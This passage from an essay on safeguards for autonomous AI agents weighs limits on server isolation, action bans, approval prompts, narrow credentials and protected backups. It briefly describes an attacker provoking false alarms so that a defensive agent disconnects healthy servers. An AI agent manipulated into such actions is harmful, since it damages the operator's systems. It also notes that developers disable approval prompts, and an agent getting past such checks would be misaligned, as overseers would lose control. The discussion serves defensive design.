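Even a reversible response needs a limit. An attacker who learned how the agent reacts could set off false alarms and make it disconnect one healthy server after another. The operator can let the agent isolate a few servers on its own and require a person to approve any more. As with AWS's tool for removing servers, the limit should keep enough capacity running for the company to operate.

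### Which precautions the objections weaken

The objections apply very differently to the four main kinds of precaution:

| Objection | Bans on an action | A prompt for each action | Narrow credentials | Protected backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction costs output | Strong if the agent needs the action often | Strong, especially for unattended work | Weak if the missing permission is rarely needed | Weak, since storage and restore tests cost relatively little |
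| People make the same mistakes | Strong against bans that apply only to agents without a reason | Weak | Supports them for people too | Supports them |
| Developers switch strict rules off | Moderate if developers can lift the ban | Strong | Weak unless broader tokens are easy to get | Very weak |
| Safety comes from trial and recovery | Strong if the action can be undone | Moderate | Weak | Supports them |
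| Delay does harm | Strong in emergencies | Strong | Moderate if the agent can't contain an attack | Very weak |

Approval prompts for routine actions are the hardest to defend. They interrupt unattended work and slow emergency responses, and developers turn them off. A prompt before a rare, permanent production change is much easier to defend because it takes little time and developers have less reason to disable it.

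Bans are hardest to justify when the agent's job requires the forbidden action, such as erasing expired customer records. Such an agent can instead work under a delay and a daily cap.

Most of the objections don't rule out narrow credentials, but the credentials need maintenance. A token that covered last month's tasks may lack the permissions for this month's, and a defensive agent that may have to isolate a server during an attack must be given permission beforehand.

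Protected backups interfere least with an agent's work, and both GitLab's experience and Wildavsky's argument support them. Backups can't undo a leak or a mistaken payment, so an operator still has to limit what an agent can disclose or spend.
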